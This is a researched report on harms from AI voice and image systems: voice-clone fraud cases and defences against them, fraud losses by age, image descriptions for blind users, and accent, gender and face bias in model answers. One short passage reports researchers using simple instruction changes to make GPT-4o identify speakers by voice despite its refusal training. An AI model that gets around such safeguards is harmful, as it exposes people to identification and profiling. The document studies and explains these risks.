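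| Emotional-reliance score | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts but slightly worse on real ones, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI reports that this fall is not statistically significant. If the two scores came from separate samples, a difference this large would be significant with about 270 prompts per model, so the test probably used fewer. There may have been no change, or a real decline that the test was too small to confirm.

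There is some reason to take the fall in the emotional reliance score seriously. OpenAI built the real set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal responses. This selection should favour a new model, which would have to fail on the same cases to do equally badly. GPT-Live-1 matched or beat its predecessor in the other five categories, including self-harm, where the score rose from 0.89 to 0.96.

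OpenAI suggests that the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, but real conversations are more ambiguous and often have a longer history. For example, a synthetic user might say that ChatGPT is the only friend they need, while a real user might ask it to stay on the line a little longer, as they have every night that month. Each request may be harmless, but a model that answers each one kindly could still encourage a habit its developers want to avoid.

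The scores help compare how two models respond to the same difficult requests. They can't show how many users become reliant on ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose hard cases rather than a representative sample. They also measure what the model does, whereas reliance is a change in the user that may take weeks to develop. OpenAI says it is introducing longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance among GPT-Live users, which could show how common the problem is. But unless the company also varies the model's behaviour at random, it will struggle, as earlier studies did, to tell whether the voice makes people lonelier or lonely people seek it out.

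## Who is most exposed to fraud, dependence and wrong descriptions?

A person's risk from a system that speaks or describes images depends on how often they encounter it, how strongly it affects them and how easily they can check what it tells them. A blind person may ask an AI system to describe things several times a day and cannot look to see whether it is right, even if they are no more trusting than a sighted person. An 80-year-old may hang up on almost every fraudulent call and still lose more than a 25-year-old would when one succeeds. Blind people and older people are both often called "vulnerable", but they need different kinds of help.

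### A familiar voice or face as proof of identity

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a case of suspected voice cloning. One morning in May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from a number she did not know. He said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying that she was sorry and scared. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave the house.

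She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. The man eventually told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When nobody was there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. This is Del Mastro's account, and police were still investigating when Arshad wrote about the case.

A few seconds of sobbing were enough, and the recording did not have to answer questions or keep up a conversation. Sobbing can also hide the odd timing or misplaced emphasis that might reveal a synthetic voice. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

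Relying on a familiar voice used to be reasonable, because few strangers could imitate one. Based on Barrington and colleagues' listening test, a matching voice multiplies by about nine the odds that the caller is the right person rather than a soundalike (100% divided by 11%), but multiplies by only 1.2 the odds that the caller is the right person rather than a clone (100% divided by 83%). A match may be somewhat stronger evidence when it is with a relative's voice that the listener knows well.

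A voice also differs from a password because people make it public whenever they post a video of themselves speaking. The security company McAfee reported that three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the original. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. According to Arshad, four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio once they ticked a box saying they had the legal right to do so.

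Fraudsters can copy faces as well. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a phishing message, according to the South China Morning Post. He was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. As Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, he sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Police said they received a report on January 29 and had made no arrests (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

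The extra people on the call probably made it more convincing, because four colleagues who independently confirm an instruction are much better evidence than one. But the same fraudsters controlled every face on this call, so the extra people confirmed nothing. The employee needed confirmation from one person the fraudsters didn't control.

### Calling back and agreeing on a code word

Both victims discovered the fraud only after they had paid, when Del Mastro phoned her daughter and the Arup employee checked with the company's head office in Britain. These were call-back checks, in which a person ends the conversation and contacts the supposed caller through a number or address they already had. Such a check works because a fraudster who controls an incoming call usually does not control the real person's phone.

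The number used for a call-back must come from an independent source. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) describes an older person who received a fake email about a security subscription in October 2024 and phoned the number it gave. The people who answered took over the person's account and wired away $50,000. A call-back can also fail if criminals have moved the real person's phone number to their own device, a fraud called SIM swapping. This seems rare, as the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints about it among about a million complaints of internet crime.

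A code word helps when the relative doesn't answer the phone. Hyun recommends that people agree on one that only they and their loved one know. The person called should ask for the word without giving hints, and it should not be a pet's name or anything else that appears online. A recording like the one Del Mastro heard could not have supplied the word. But a frightened relative might forget it, so a caller's failure to give it does not prove the call is fake. The family would still need to try other ways of reaching the relative.

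Asking the caller ordinary questions is a much weaker check. A woman interviewed for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) had posted online that her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed veterinary clinic, which wanted more than $780 for surgery. She said the callers had a perfect answer to every question. Her husband then phoned the city police, who told him it was a scam. Nothing in her account suggests that the callers used AI, but ordinary questions are an equally weak check against a cloned voice.

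Prakash suggests asking someone on a video call to turn their head or pick up a pencil, because this can distort a generated face. This test may catch a poor fake, but it becomes less useful as the software improves. Calling the person back avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws. Bell (2026), in *How to protect your family from AI voice-cloning scams*, warns that hearing a loved one's voice doesn't always prove that it is them.

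Remembering to check is the hard part. Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone and made sure she was alone, which left her little chance to think or to ask anyone. Families and companies therefore need to decide in advance how they will check. A company can require a call-back and a second person's approval for every large transfer, so that an employee does not have to decide whether to doubt the boss. One woman told Gallup that her accounting work involved this kind of confirmation call, but she still lost money to a fraudulent advertisement on social media, where no such rule applied.

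### Losses by age, and how much involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received reports of $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The table gives the figures for people who stated their age, with averages calculated from the totals.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
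| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Most of this money has no known connection with AI. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but lost $352 million, or 39% of the losses reported in those complaints.

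Even the $893 million is a poor measure of losses from cloned voices. About $632 million of it came from investment fraud, in which criminals may use AI to write thousands of messages as well as to make videos of celebrities. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which criminals clone a loved one's voice to fake an emergency, at just over $5 million, or roughly $1 in every $4,000 of all reported losses.

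The true figures are probably higher, because the FBI depends on victims to mention AI and acknowledges that many do not realise how much it may be involved. Gallup asked about AI directly in a survey of 5,173 American adults in early 2026, and 12% of the scams that respondents described included AI or a deepfake. This figure also depends on victims' impressions, and some may have blamed AI for an ordinary fake website or a human actor. The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately only in 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

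### Are older people easier to deceive?

Surveys of victims do not support the idea that people become easier to deceive as they get older, though the losses in the table might suggest it. Gallup found that 6% of adults lost money to a scam in 2025, with no difference by age. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) also found similar rates across age groups in 2024.

The surveys and the official figures differ partly because Gallup counted victims, while the totals in the FBI's table depend heavily on how much each victim lost. People in their sixties have usually had more time to save than people in their twenties, so a successful fraud can take more from them. Victims are also less likely to report small losses, which widens the gap between the surveys and the official figures. They told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 3% of scams that cost less than $125, compared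 with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

Reports to the FTC for 2024 follow the same pattern. Relative to their share of the population, people aged 60 and over reported losing money less often than younger adults, but their median loss was higher, at $900, and rose to $1,650 for those over 80. Among older adults who reported a loss, the 5% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money lost. About 74% of older adults' reports involved no loss. The FTC says older adults may be better at avoiding fraud, more willing to report a failed attempt, or both.

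People of different ages can fall victim to fraud at the same rate without being equally easy to deceive. If older people encountered half as many scams and each one was twice as likely to succeed, a survey would find the same share of victims. Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* reports that 73% of the 9,397 adults surveyed in 2025 had experienced an online scam or attack at some time, and that such experiences were common in every age group. These figures do not show the number of attempts per person, which researchers would need to calculate how often each attempt succeeds.

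Experiments can hold the number of attempts constant. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, every participant judged whether media were real or synthetic, and older people did worse, especially with audio and with video that had sound. However, age accounted for only 4% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about −0.2. If scores followed a bell curve, about 57% of the younger half would score above the median, compared with 43% of the older half. Knowing about synthetic media made no significant difference. People who said they were highly familiar with it got 51.9% right, and people who had not known about it got 51.1%.

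The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues on persuasion and by Cohn and colleagues on credibility found even less of an age difference. These results don't support the general claim that older people are more easily persuaded by a voice. But the experiments used political clips and everyday information, not a call about a kidnapped child, so they don't show whether fear or urgency affects older people more.

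Some kinds of fraud do affect older people more. In 2024, they were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to fake technical support, and 36% more likely to report losing it to someone who impersonated the government. People over 80 lost the most money to frauds that began with a phone call. For older adults as a whole, the median loss was $2,210 for frauds that began with a call and $650 for those that began on social media. Speech may not explain this difference, because callers often impersonated businesses or officials, while many losses on social media came from online shopping.

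Relatives and friends filed about 16% of the fraud reports the FTC received for people over 80, and the median loss in the reports they filed was $6,000. An older person who lives alone and doesn't discuss money with anyone may have nobody else who would notice a fraud and report it. The FTC cannot count frauds that nobody discovers, and its estimates of the total cost of fraud to older adults in 2024 range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion.

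Scam losses also differ by race, ethnicity and education. According to *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), 9% of Hispanic adults and 8% of Black adults lost money to a scam in 2025, compared with 5% of White adults. The rate was 7% for people without a bachelor's degree and 4% for people with one. The survey does not show whether the groups with higher rates received more scam attempts, had fewer ways to check them or were easier to persuade.

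A small loss can also do more damage to a poorer household, even though it barely changes a total in the billions. Among households with incomes below $80,000, 28% described the scam as a severe financial hardship and another 30% as a moderate one. A woman in her sixties told Gallup that the $100 she lost could have paid for food or a month's petrol, and that her family relied on food pantries.

### Voices for people who have trouble hearing or reading

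Synthetic speech can also make information easier to follow. *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Patti Adank and Han Wang, who had expected listeners to have more trouble with cloned voices than with real ones. The researchers cloned ten speakers from different parts of England with the ElevenLabs software and mixed real and cloned sentences with steady background noise at four levels. Eighty British listeners typed what they heard. They identified 67.5% of the words from the clones and 54.1% from the real speakers, and the advantage was consistent at all four noise levels.

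These listeners were between 18 and 35 years old. According to the press release, the clones also did better with elderly volunteers, with American listeners and with a filter that imitates a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. Results from people with normal hearing listening to a simulated implant may not apply to people who use one. The tests also used scripted sentences and steady noise, which is easier to ignore than other conversations in a restaurant.

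The clones seem to be clearer than natural speech partly because they lack its tiny variations in pitch and loudness. People who have lost their voice to throat cancer or another illness might therefore be easier to understand if they used a device that speaks in a copy of it. Hearing aids might also use the technique to make speech clearer.

The same clarity could help a fraudster. On a bad line, a grandparent with poor hearing might understand a clone of their grandchild's voice better than the real one. Newman and Schwarz also found that people consider a speaker more credible when the sound is good. But Adank and Wang measured how many words people understood, not whether they believed what they heard, so whether the extra clarity makes fraud more successful is still untested. People who heard the same sentence from a clone and a real speaker picked out the real one 70.4% of the time,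 but someone answering the phone hears only one voice and can't make that comparison.

For people who read with difficulty, a voice may be the only practical way to get a long answer. Experiments that compare speech with text mostly show how a voice affects people who could have read the words instead. A person with severe dyslexia may give up halfway through a written answer, so listening could leave them better informed even if it makes some errors harder to notice.

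Speech has a particular disadvantage for people with reading problems, because checking a doubtful answer against the transcript or a website requires reading. An assistant could help by speaking in short sections, naming its sources aloud and repeating a single sentence on request. This would address the difficulty that González and colleagues found with long spoken explanations, though their experiment did not focus on this group.

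### Children, teenagers and dependence

The studies of loneliness and emotional dependence described earlier mostly followed adults, including university students, so they cannot show how a ten-year-old would respond to a toy or cartoon character that replies.

More is known about crimes against young people, some of which depend on images. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of someone unless the victim sends money or more pictures. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025, including 11,316 from people under 20. Sextortion made up 36% of all complaints from that age group, compared with 3% of complaints from people aged 60 and over.

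Image generators could make this crime easier. According to the FBI, criminals sometimes begin by claiming they already have a revealing picture of the victim. A criminal who had no such picture used to be bluffing, but can now generate one from an ordinary photograph. Children aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints of all kinds in 2025, and 355 of those complaints mentioned AI. These figures do not show how many of the 355 involved a fake picture, and a frightened child may not know or want to say how the criminal got the picture.

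Financial losses are a particularly poor measure of the harm sextortion does to young people. Victims under 20 lost an average of about $115 per complaint, but the FBI warns that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help. Knowing that a picture is fake may be little comfort to a teenager whose classmates might believe it. Having an adult they can tell without fear of punishment matters more.

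### Image descriptions that blind users cannot check by eye

Blind and low-vision people use AI systems to read letters, identify food and describe photographs. Many previously had to ask a relative or call a sighted volunteer who could look through their phone's camera. The title of a 2025 study of visual privacy, *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, describes this change. Someone who no longer has to show their mother a bank statement or medical letter gains privacy as well as convenience. Using such a tool every day is therefore different from emotional reliance, and may make a person less dependent on others.

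Users often cannot tell when a description is wrong. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision people were generally cautious about AI descriptions. One participant noticed a mistake in a measurement only because they already knew the subject; the system had given no sign that the measurement might be wrong. The study points out that descriptions deserve the least trust when users have no other way to check them, which is often why they turned to the AI system.

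Blind and low-vision users have found ways to check at least some answers. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans a can's barcode first and, if the scan identifies beans, trusts the AI system when it does too. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the system if it answers "bottle" three times. A third participant, when dealing with money or an important document, hangs up on an AI system that behaves oddly and calls a human volunteer.

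The barcode is a much better check than the repeated photographs because it doesn't depend on the same model. Suppose a system misidentifies one object in ten. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all three photographs wrong only one time in 1,000. But if an unusual label or a misleading shape causes the mistake, the system may repeat it from every angle, and the chance of three wrong answers could stay close to one in ten. A model that guesses from the wording of the question, as in a mirage, could also give the same answer each time. Repeated photographs help when the problem is blur, glare or an object partly outside the frame.

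Comparing different systems can reveal more mistakes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind people already run the same picture through several apps, and it tests a tool that shows them where descriptions from different models disagree. The tool made users more sceptical. When two descriptions conflict, at least one must be wrong, but matching descriptions can also be wrong because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

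Touch can sometimes help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a system that let blind people explore the parts of an image by touch instead of only reading a caption. Using it also made them more sceptical of AI errors. But greater scepticism doesn't always help, because a person who doubts every description equally may have to go back to asking relatives.

Studies disagree about how much blind people trust these tools. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites research in which some users misunderstood how AI works and considered it more authoritative than it is. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) mentions one study in which users were often sceptical and dissatisfied, and a later two-week diary study in which 20 participants were generally satisfied with one app. The app still made mistakes, but as participants came to trust it more, some began using it for important tasks such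 as inspecting medical records.

This growth in trust is understandable. If an app describes clothes and food packets correctly for two weeks, its user has good evidence that it can do that. But a medical record is harder to read correctly, and a wrong number may have no immediate effect that would reveal the error. The user could ask a pharmacist to confirm a dose or have ordinary text-recognition software read the same page aloud. No such software exists for a photograph of a rash, so the user still needs someone who can see it.

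## Are people treated differently because of how they sound or look?

People may judge a synthetic speaker by its apparent gender, accent or ethnicity. A system may also understand some users less well, or give them different answers, because of their voices or faces.

### Male and female voices with the same instructions

Men and women often differ in how they argue as well as how they sound, so when they try to persuade someone, it is hard to tell which difference the listener is responding to. With an AI system, researchers can change the voice and keep the instructions the same. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a Brigham Young University experiment, 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or female voice.

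Overall, the gender of the voice made no difference to how persuasive the agents were. But female voices, unlike male voices, were at a disadvantage when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. If listeners expect women to care more about childcare than defence, for example, a female voice might win less support for a larger military budget than a male voice. The phone-call experiments by Jia and colleagues had a similar result in sales, where a voice's gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

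The agents followed the same prompt but had no fixed script. Listeners may have interrupted the female voices more often or raised different objections, and the agents would then have replied differently. The penalty therefore includes any effect the voice had on the conversation, as it would in a real call.

### Accent and ethnicity in synthetic voices

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann asked 180 people in the UK to rate how trustworthy 12 speakers sounded, from 1 to 7. A third of the listeners were White, a third Black and a third South Asian. Six speakers were human and six were commercial synthetic voices, with one man and one woman of each ethnicity in each set. The synthetic voices had British, Nigerian or Indian accents, and all 12 speakers said short sentences such as "Hi,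 the shops are still open."

The table shows how much higher each group's average rating was than the Black human speakers' average when the human speakers used their natural tone.

| | Human speakers | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.77 | +1.25 |
| South Asian | +0.24 | +1.25 |
| Black | 0 | +1.27 |

All three groups of listeners favoured the White human speakers over the other human speakers, but ratings of the synthetic voices hardly differed. This doesn't necessarily mean that listeners are less prejudiced when a machine is talking, because the voices also differed in pace. The two Black human speakers took about 2.3 seconds per sentence, the two White ones about 1.5, and the synthetic voices all between 1.4 and 1.6. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra second was associated with a rating 0.59 points lower, so pace alone could account for about 0.5 of the 0.77-point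 gap.

Pace probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When the human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, the Black speakers talked almost as fast as the White ones, but a gap of 0.50 points remained. With only two human speakers per ethnicity, the remaining gap could reflect prejudice or these particular speakers' voices.

In another experiment, an accent had the opposite effect of what the researchers expected. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, asked 1,250 people in the UK to read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. About 1,000 of them then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. The script and actor were the same for everyone, but the synthetic voice had either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier research with real voices had found people tend to consider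 foreign-accented speakers less credible, so the researchers predicted the Indian accent would weaken the accusation.

People who heard the Indian accent thought the politician was more likely to be guilty, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They also found the video more reliable and less likely to be fake. This was true whether or not they were warned that the video was a deepfake.

Spearing and colleagues tentatively suggest that British listeners notice the flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar. Among people who were not warned, those who suspected a fake gave lower guilt ratings if they had heard the British accent (a correlation of −0.24). For the Indian accent, the correlation was only −0.10 and not significant. But with about 250 people per group, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p is about 0.11). The researchers also used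 only one voice for each accent, and one may have been better made. If their explanation is right, the result means that a fake of someone with an unfamiliar accent is harder to detect, not that listeners favour people with Indian accents.

### What speech reveals and typing can hide

Someone who asks an AI "Should I ask for a promotion?" aloud reveals their pitch, pace and accent, and can't easily hide them. In a typed question, spelling and word choice may hint at where the writer comes from, but the writer can edit them. A transcript of speech leaves out most of the vocal information, but a model like GPT-4o, which processes audio in a single network, receives the sound itself.

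*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that software can use a voice to estimate a speaker's age, gender, race and emotional state, or to recognise the individual. Photographs can reveal similar information. When a user sends a picture to ask about a rash on the neck, it may also show their face, a necklace with a religious symbol and their bedroom.

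When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o for release in 2024, it distinguished between ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution. Ungrounded inference is guessing something the audio alone cannot establish, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution is naming something the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse when a user asks how intelligent a speaker is, but to give a hedged answer about an accent, such as saying that the person sounds British.

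An early version of GPT-4o responded correctly to such requests 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time. With simple changes to the instructions, however, He and colleagues got the model to identify public figures by voice. They used recent clips and removed those in which the words alone revealed who was speaking. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100% for Donald Trump.

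He and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to recognise emotions in a workplace, a use of AI that European Union law largely prohibits. They then gave it 174 recordings of happy or angry speech from a simulated law office. The model refused to name the emotion in only 43.1% of cases, but it refused every time when it received transcripts instead.

### Misheard words over a long call

A system that mishears a question is unlikely to give a good answer. The usual measure of mishearing is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared the error rate for mainstream American or southern British English with the highest error rate for any accent. The average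 gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English.

These are the worst cases in each set, and the averages include some old systems. But newer systems were not reliably fairer. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the most recent system's gap was back at the long-run average. In the other, even the system that did best on Vietnamese English made about 10 more errors per 100 words on it than on mainstream American English.

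Native speakers of English are affected too. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes research in the US Pacific Northwest in which systems made the fewest errors for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. The paper also cites work in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), standard training data often miss the changing sounds, vocabulary and style of African American English.

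Developers may also fail to notice the problem. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports on the 16 systems they studied considered accent diversity. A new model can therefore look like an improvement while it gets worse for some speakers. On one set of simple sentences, a 2023 Meta model had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI model for people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda.

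Even a gap of a few percentage points in error rate matters over a long call. Suppose an insurer's voice assistant mishears 2% of one caller's words and 5% of another's. Each caller says 1,000 words, and the assistant must get 30 of them right, such as the digits of a policy number, the dates of a hospital stay and the name of a drug. If errors are independent and equally likely for each of a caller's words, the assistant has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting all 30 right for the first caller and a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) for the second. The last row of the table adds a caller whose error rate is 9 points above the first caller's, the smallest average gap that Metzger and colleagues found.

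| Words misheard | Five-word request fully correct | All 30 key words correct | Errors in 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 55% | 20 |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 50 |
| 11% | 56% | 3% | 110 |

In practice, errors aren't independent. A system that mishears a surname once will probably mishear it again when the caller repeats it, so some callers would have no trouble while others would get stuck on a single word. A language model can often use context to correct a misheard word in an ordinary sentence, but not a misheard digit in a policy number.

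### Different answers to the same words

A system may help some people less than others even when it understands them all equally well. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for this with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did marginally but not significantly worse with these voices than with OpenAI's preset voices. The voice also did not affect how consistently the model refused unsafe requests. These results are reassuring about questions with one right answer, but a voice could influence advice much more easily.

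He et al. played GPT-4o the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 43 synthetic voices and asked it each time whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (35%). For a sentence about selling makeup, the figures were 45% and 26%. With so few voices, the first gap is only borderline significant and the second could easily be chance. Some variations of the test showed less bias or none. The experiment is some evidence that a voice can change a decision that should depend only on the words, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o consistently favors men.

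A larger experiment found that the helpfulness of speech models' answers differed between voices. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to produce 40 questions, each with and without hesitations, in six English accents and in male and female voices. Three speech models gave 2,880 answers in total. An AI judge, which had no information about how the speaker sounded, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average rating was lowest for answers to the Eastern European female voice (3.15) and highest for answers to the southern British female voice (3.62).

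The models were about equally polite to everyone. Poorly rated answers were usually short and generic, with a median length of 269 characters compared with 517 for highly rated ones. A user would find this difference hard to detect, because someone who gets two polite but vague sentences doesn't know that another caller got a detailed plan.

The evidence for an accent effect is mixed. Across all the models, the AI judge's helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly by accent (p = 0.33). But when 18 people picked the best and worst answers from sets of four, they ranked answers to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below answers to those with American accents. They ranked answers to speakers with Indian accents highest, so the models did not simply give native speakers better answers. Each combination of accent and gender came from a single speaker, so something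 else about that person's voice could explain the differences. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports a similar spread, in which 15% to 33% of answers were of low quality depending on accent and gender, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Better models may reduce the problem. All but four of the 879 poorly rated answers came from two of the three models, and the strongest, Qwen3-Omni, showed only small differences between accents. Teaching models not to mention accents probably wouldn't help, because a voice can apparently affect an answer even when the model cannot name the accent. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked the three models to name the speaker's accent, the models were right only 19.4% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected by chance.

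*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people to avoid the limits of synthetic voices and single speakers. To study gender, it used clips of 91 actors reading the same 12 neutral sentences. To study accent, it used one paragraph read by 406 people, drawn from native speakers of six languages. It gave 12 audio models five open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or reviewing them as a job candidate.

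Lin and colleagues scored bias from 0 to 100. For gender, the score is the percentage of suggestions to one group that would have to change to match the suggestions to the other. Across the models, it averaged 14 for hobbies, 12 for short stories about an imaginary person, 11 for shopping and only 2 for job candidates. The highest score, 46, came from the model DeSTA, which more often suggested cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. By this formula, 54% of DeSTA's suggestions to women and men overlapped, although Lin and colleagues describe the two sets as barely overlapping.

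Gender had a statistically significant effect in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task, compared with 19 of 60 for accent. The low scores for job candidates may mean that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in hiring, where it is an obvious legal risk. A developer who tested only hiring would conclude that most of these models were almost unbiased.

### Judgements that change with a face

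Photographs pose an extra difficulty for researchers because two people rarely differ only in their faces. One may be wearing a better suit or standing in a smarter office. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) solved this with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. An image generator made ten versions of each, changing the apparent race and gender of the face but keeping the clothes, pose and background.

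They showed pairs of these versions to several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked who appeared to earn more. The models generally favoured men, and Black women often lost to every other group. In 79% of the possible pairings of groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one group over the other more than 90% of the time. Because the model had to pick one of two nearly identical pictures, even a slight leaning could decide almost every choice, so this result does not mean that it assumed large differences in income. The researchers discarded pairs if the model refused to answer or changed its choice when they swapped the order.

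Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a real decision by asking models to recommend annual salaries. They combined the 480 portraits with 50 short biographies per occupation, making 24,000 cases. Recommendations for the same biography changed with the face. The size and direction of the gaps varied between models and occupations. The gaps were largest for chief executives, for whom some models recommended much lower salaries if the face was not white. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that treats nurses equally will also treat executives equally.

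A model that refuses to guess a trait may still have stereotypes about it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested image models from Google and OpenAI with AI-generated faces. Both consistently refused to answer when asked whether a person in a picture was gay or straight. But when asked to make 1,002 faces look gay or straight, and Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, Google's model almost always complied. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the source of the faces.

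Datta and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83–88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets came from the same type of request. The models had therefore drawn the two groups in consistently different ways, which shows that a model can apply in a picture the same ungrounded inference that it refuses to state in words. This is not evidence about whether real people's sexual orientation shows in their faces, because the people in the pictures did not exist.

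### When adapting to a speaker is a service

Some differences in treatment are fair. A speech recogniser serves its user better if it adjusts to a Glasgow accent, and so does an assistant that slows down for someone learning English. A health service might want its phone system to notice that a caller is struggling to breathe. Even DeSTA's hobby suggestions can be defended. The actors' sentences contained nothing about their interests, and if more women than men enjoy yoga, a model that suggests it to women will be right more often than one that ignores gender.

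That defence assumes that the system identifies the group correctly. Liu and Mitra (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested speech models that state a speaker's gender and found that all of them relied on what speakers said rather than how they sounded. When the words and voice suggested different genders, the worst model got the speaker's gender wrong 90% of the time. A man who asks for help with a topic that the model associates with women could therefore receive advice meant for a woman, even though his voice indicated that he was a man.

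Asking users about themselves also gives an assistant better information than guessing from the group they seem to belong to. It can ask what they enjoy. If a drug's dose depends on a patient's sex, it should ask about that too, rather than infer it from a low voice. Guessing is easiest to justify when asking would take too long, as with the breathless caller, or when a wrong guess is harmless and the user can see and correct it, as with an assistant that talks too slowly.

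Lin and colleagues offer a test for other cases. If a trait is irrelevant to the request and the user hasn't mentioned it, people who say the same words should get the same range of answers. By this standard, a system may speak at different speeds to different listeners if that helps everyone understand the same advice, but it may not give someone less thorough advice because of their accent or suggest a lower salary because of their face.

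When a trait is connected with something relevant, it helps to trace how it affects the result. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does this for systems that score job applications, drawing on US employment law. It separates the effect that runs through qualifications, which an employer may be able to defend as a business necessity, from the effect that runs through stand-ins for race or gender, such as names and addresses. The rest is the direct effect of the trait itself. Suppose one group scores 8 points lower than another on average, with 5 points coming from less work experience, 2 from names and addresses and 1 directly from race. The employer might be able to defend the 5 points but not the other 3. An audit that reported only the total would not show how much of the gap falls into each part.

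The direct effect is harder to exclude when an application includes a voice recording or photograph, because these reveal the trait. He and colleagues therefore recommend the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the information it needs. A pronunciation tutor needs the learner's voice, but a telephone line that reads out bank balances needs only the caller's words. Giving the language model a transcript would be enough for the telephone line, and would prevent the caller's tone and pitch from biasing the reply.

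But a transcript can also create inequality. The recogniser removes a caller's accent but may make more mistakes because of it, and the language model has no recording to check them against. A bank choosing between the two designs would need to test both with its own customers' accents, comparing how many words each design gets wrong and how much its answers change when only the voice changes.

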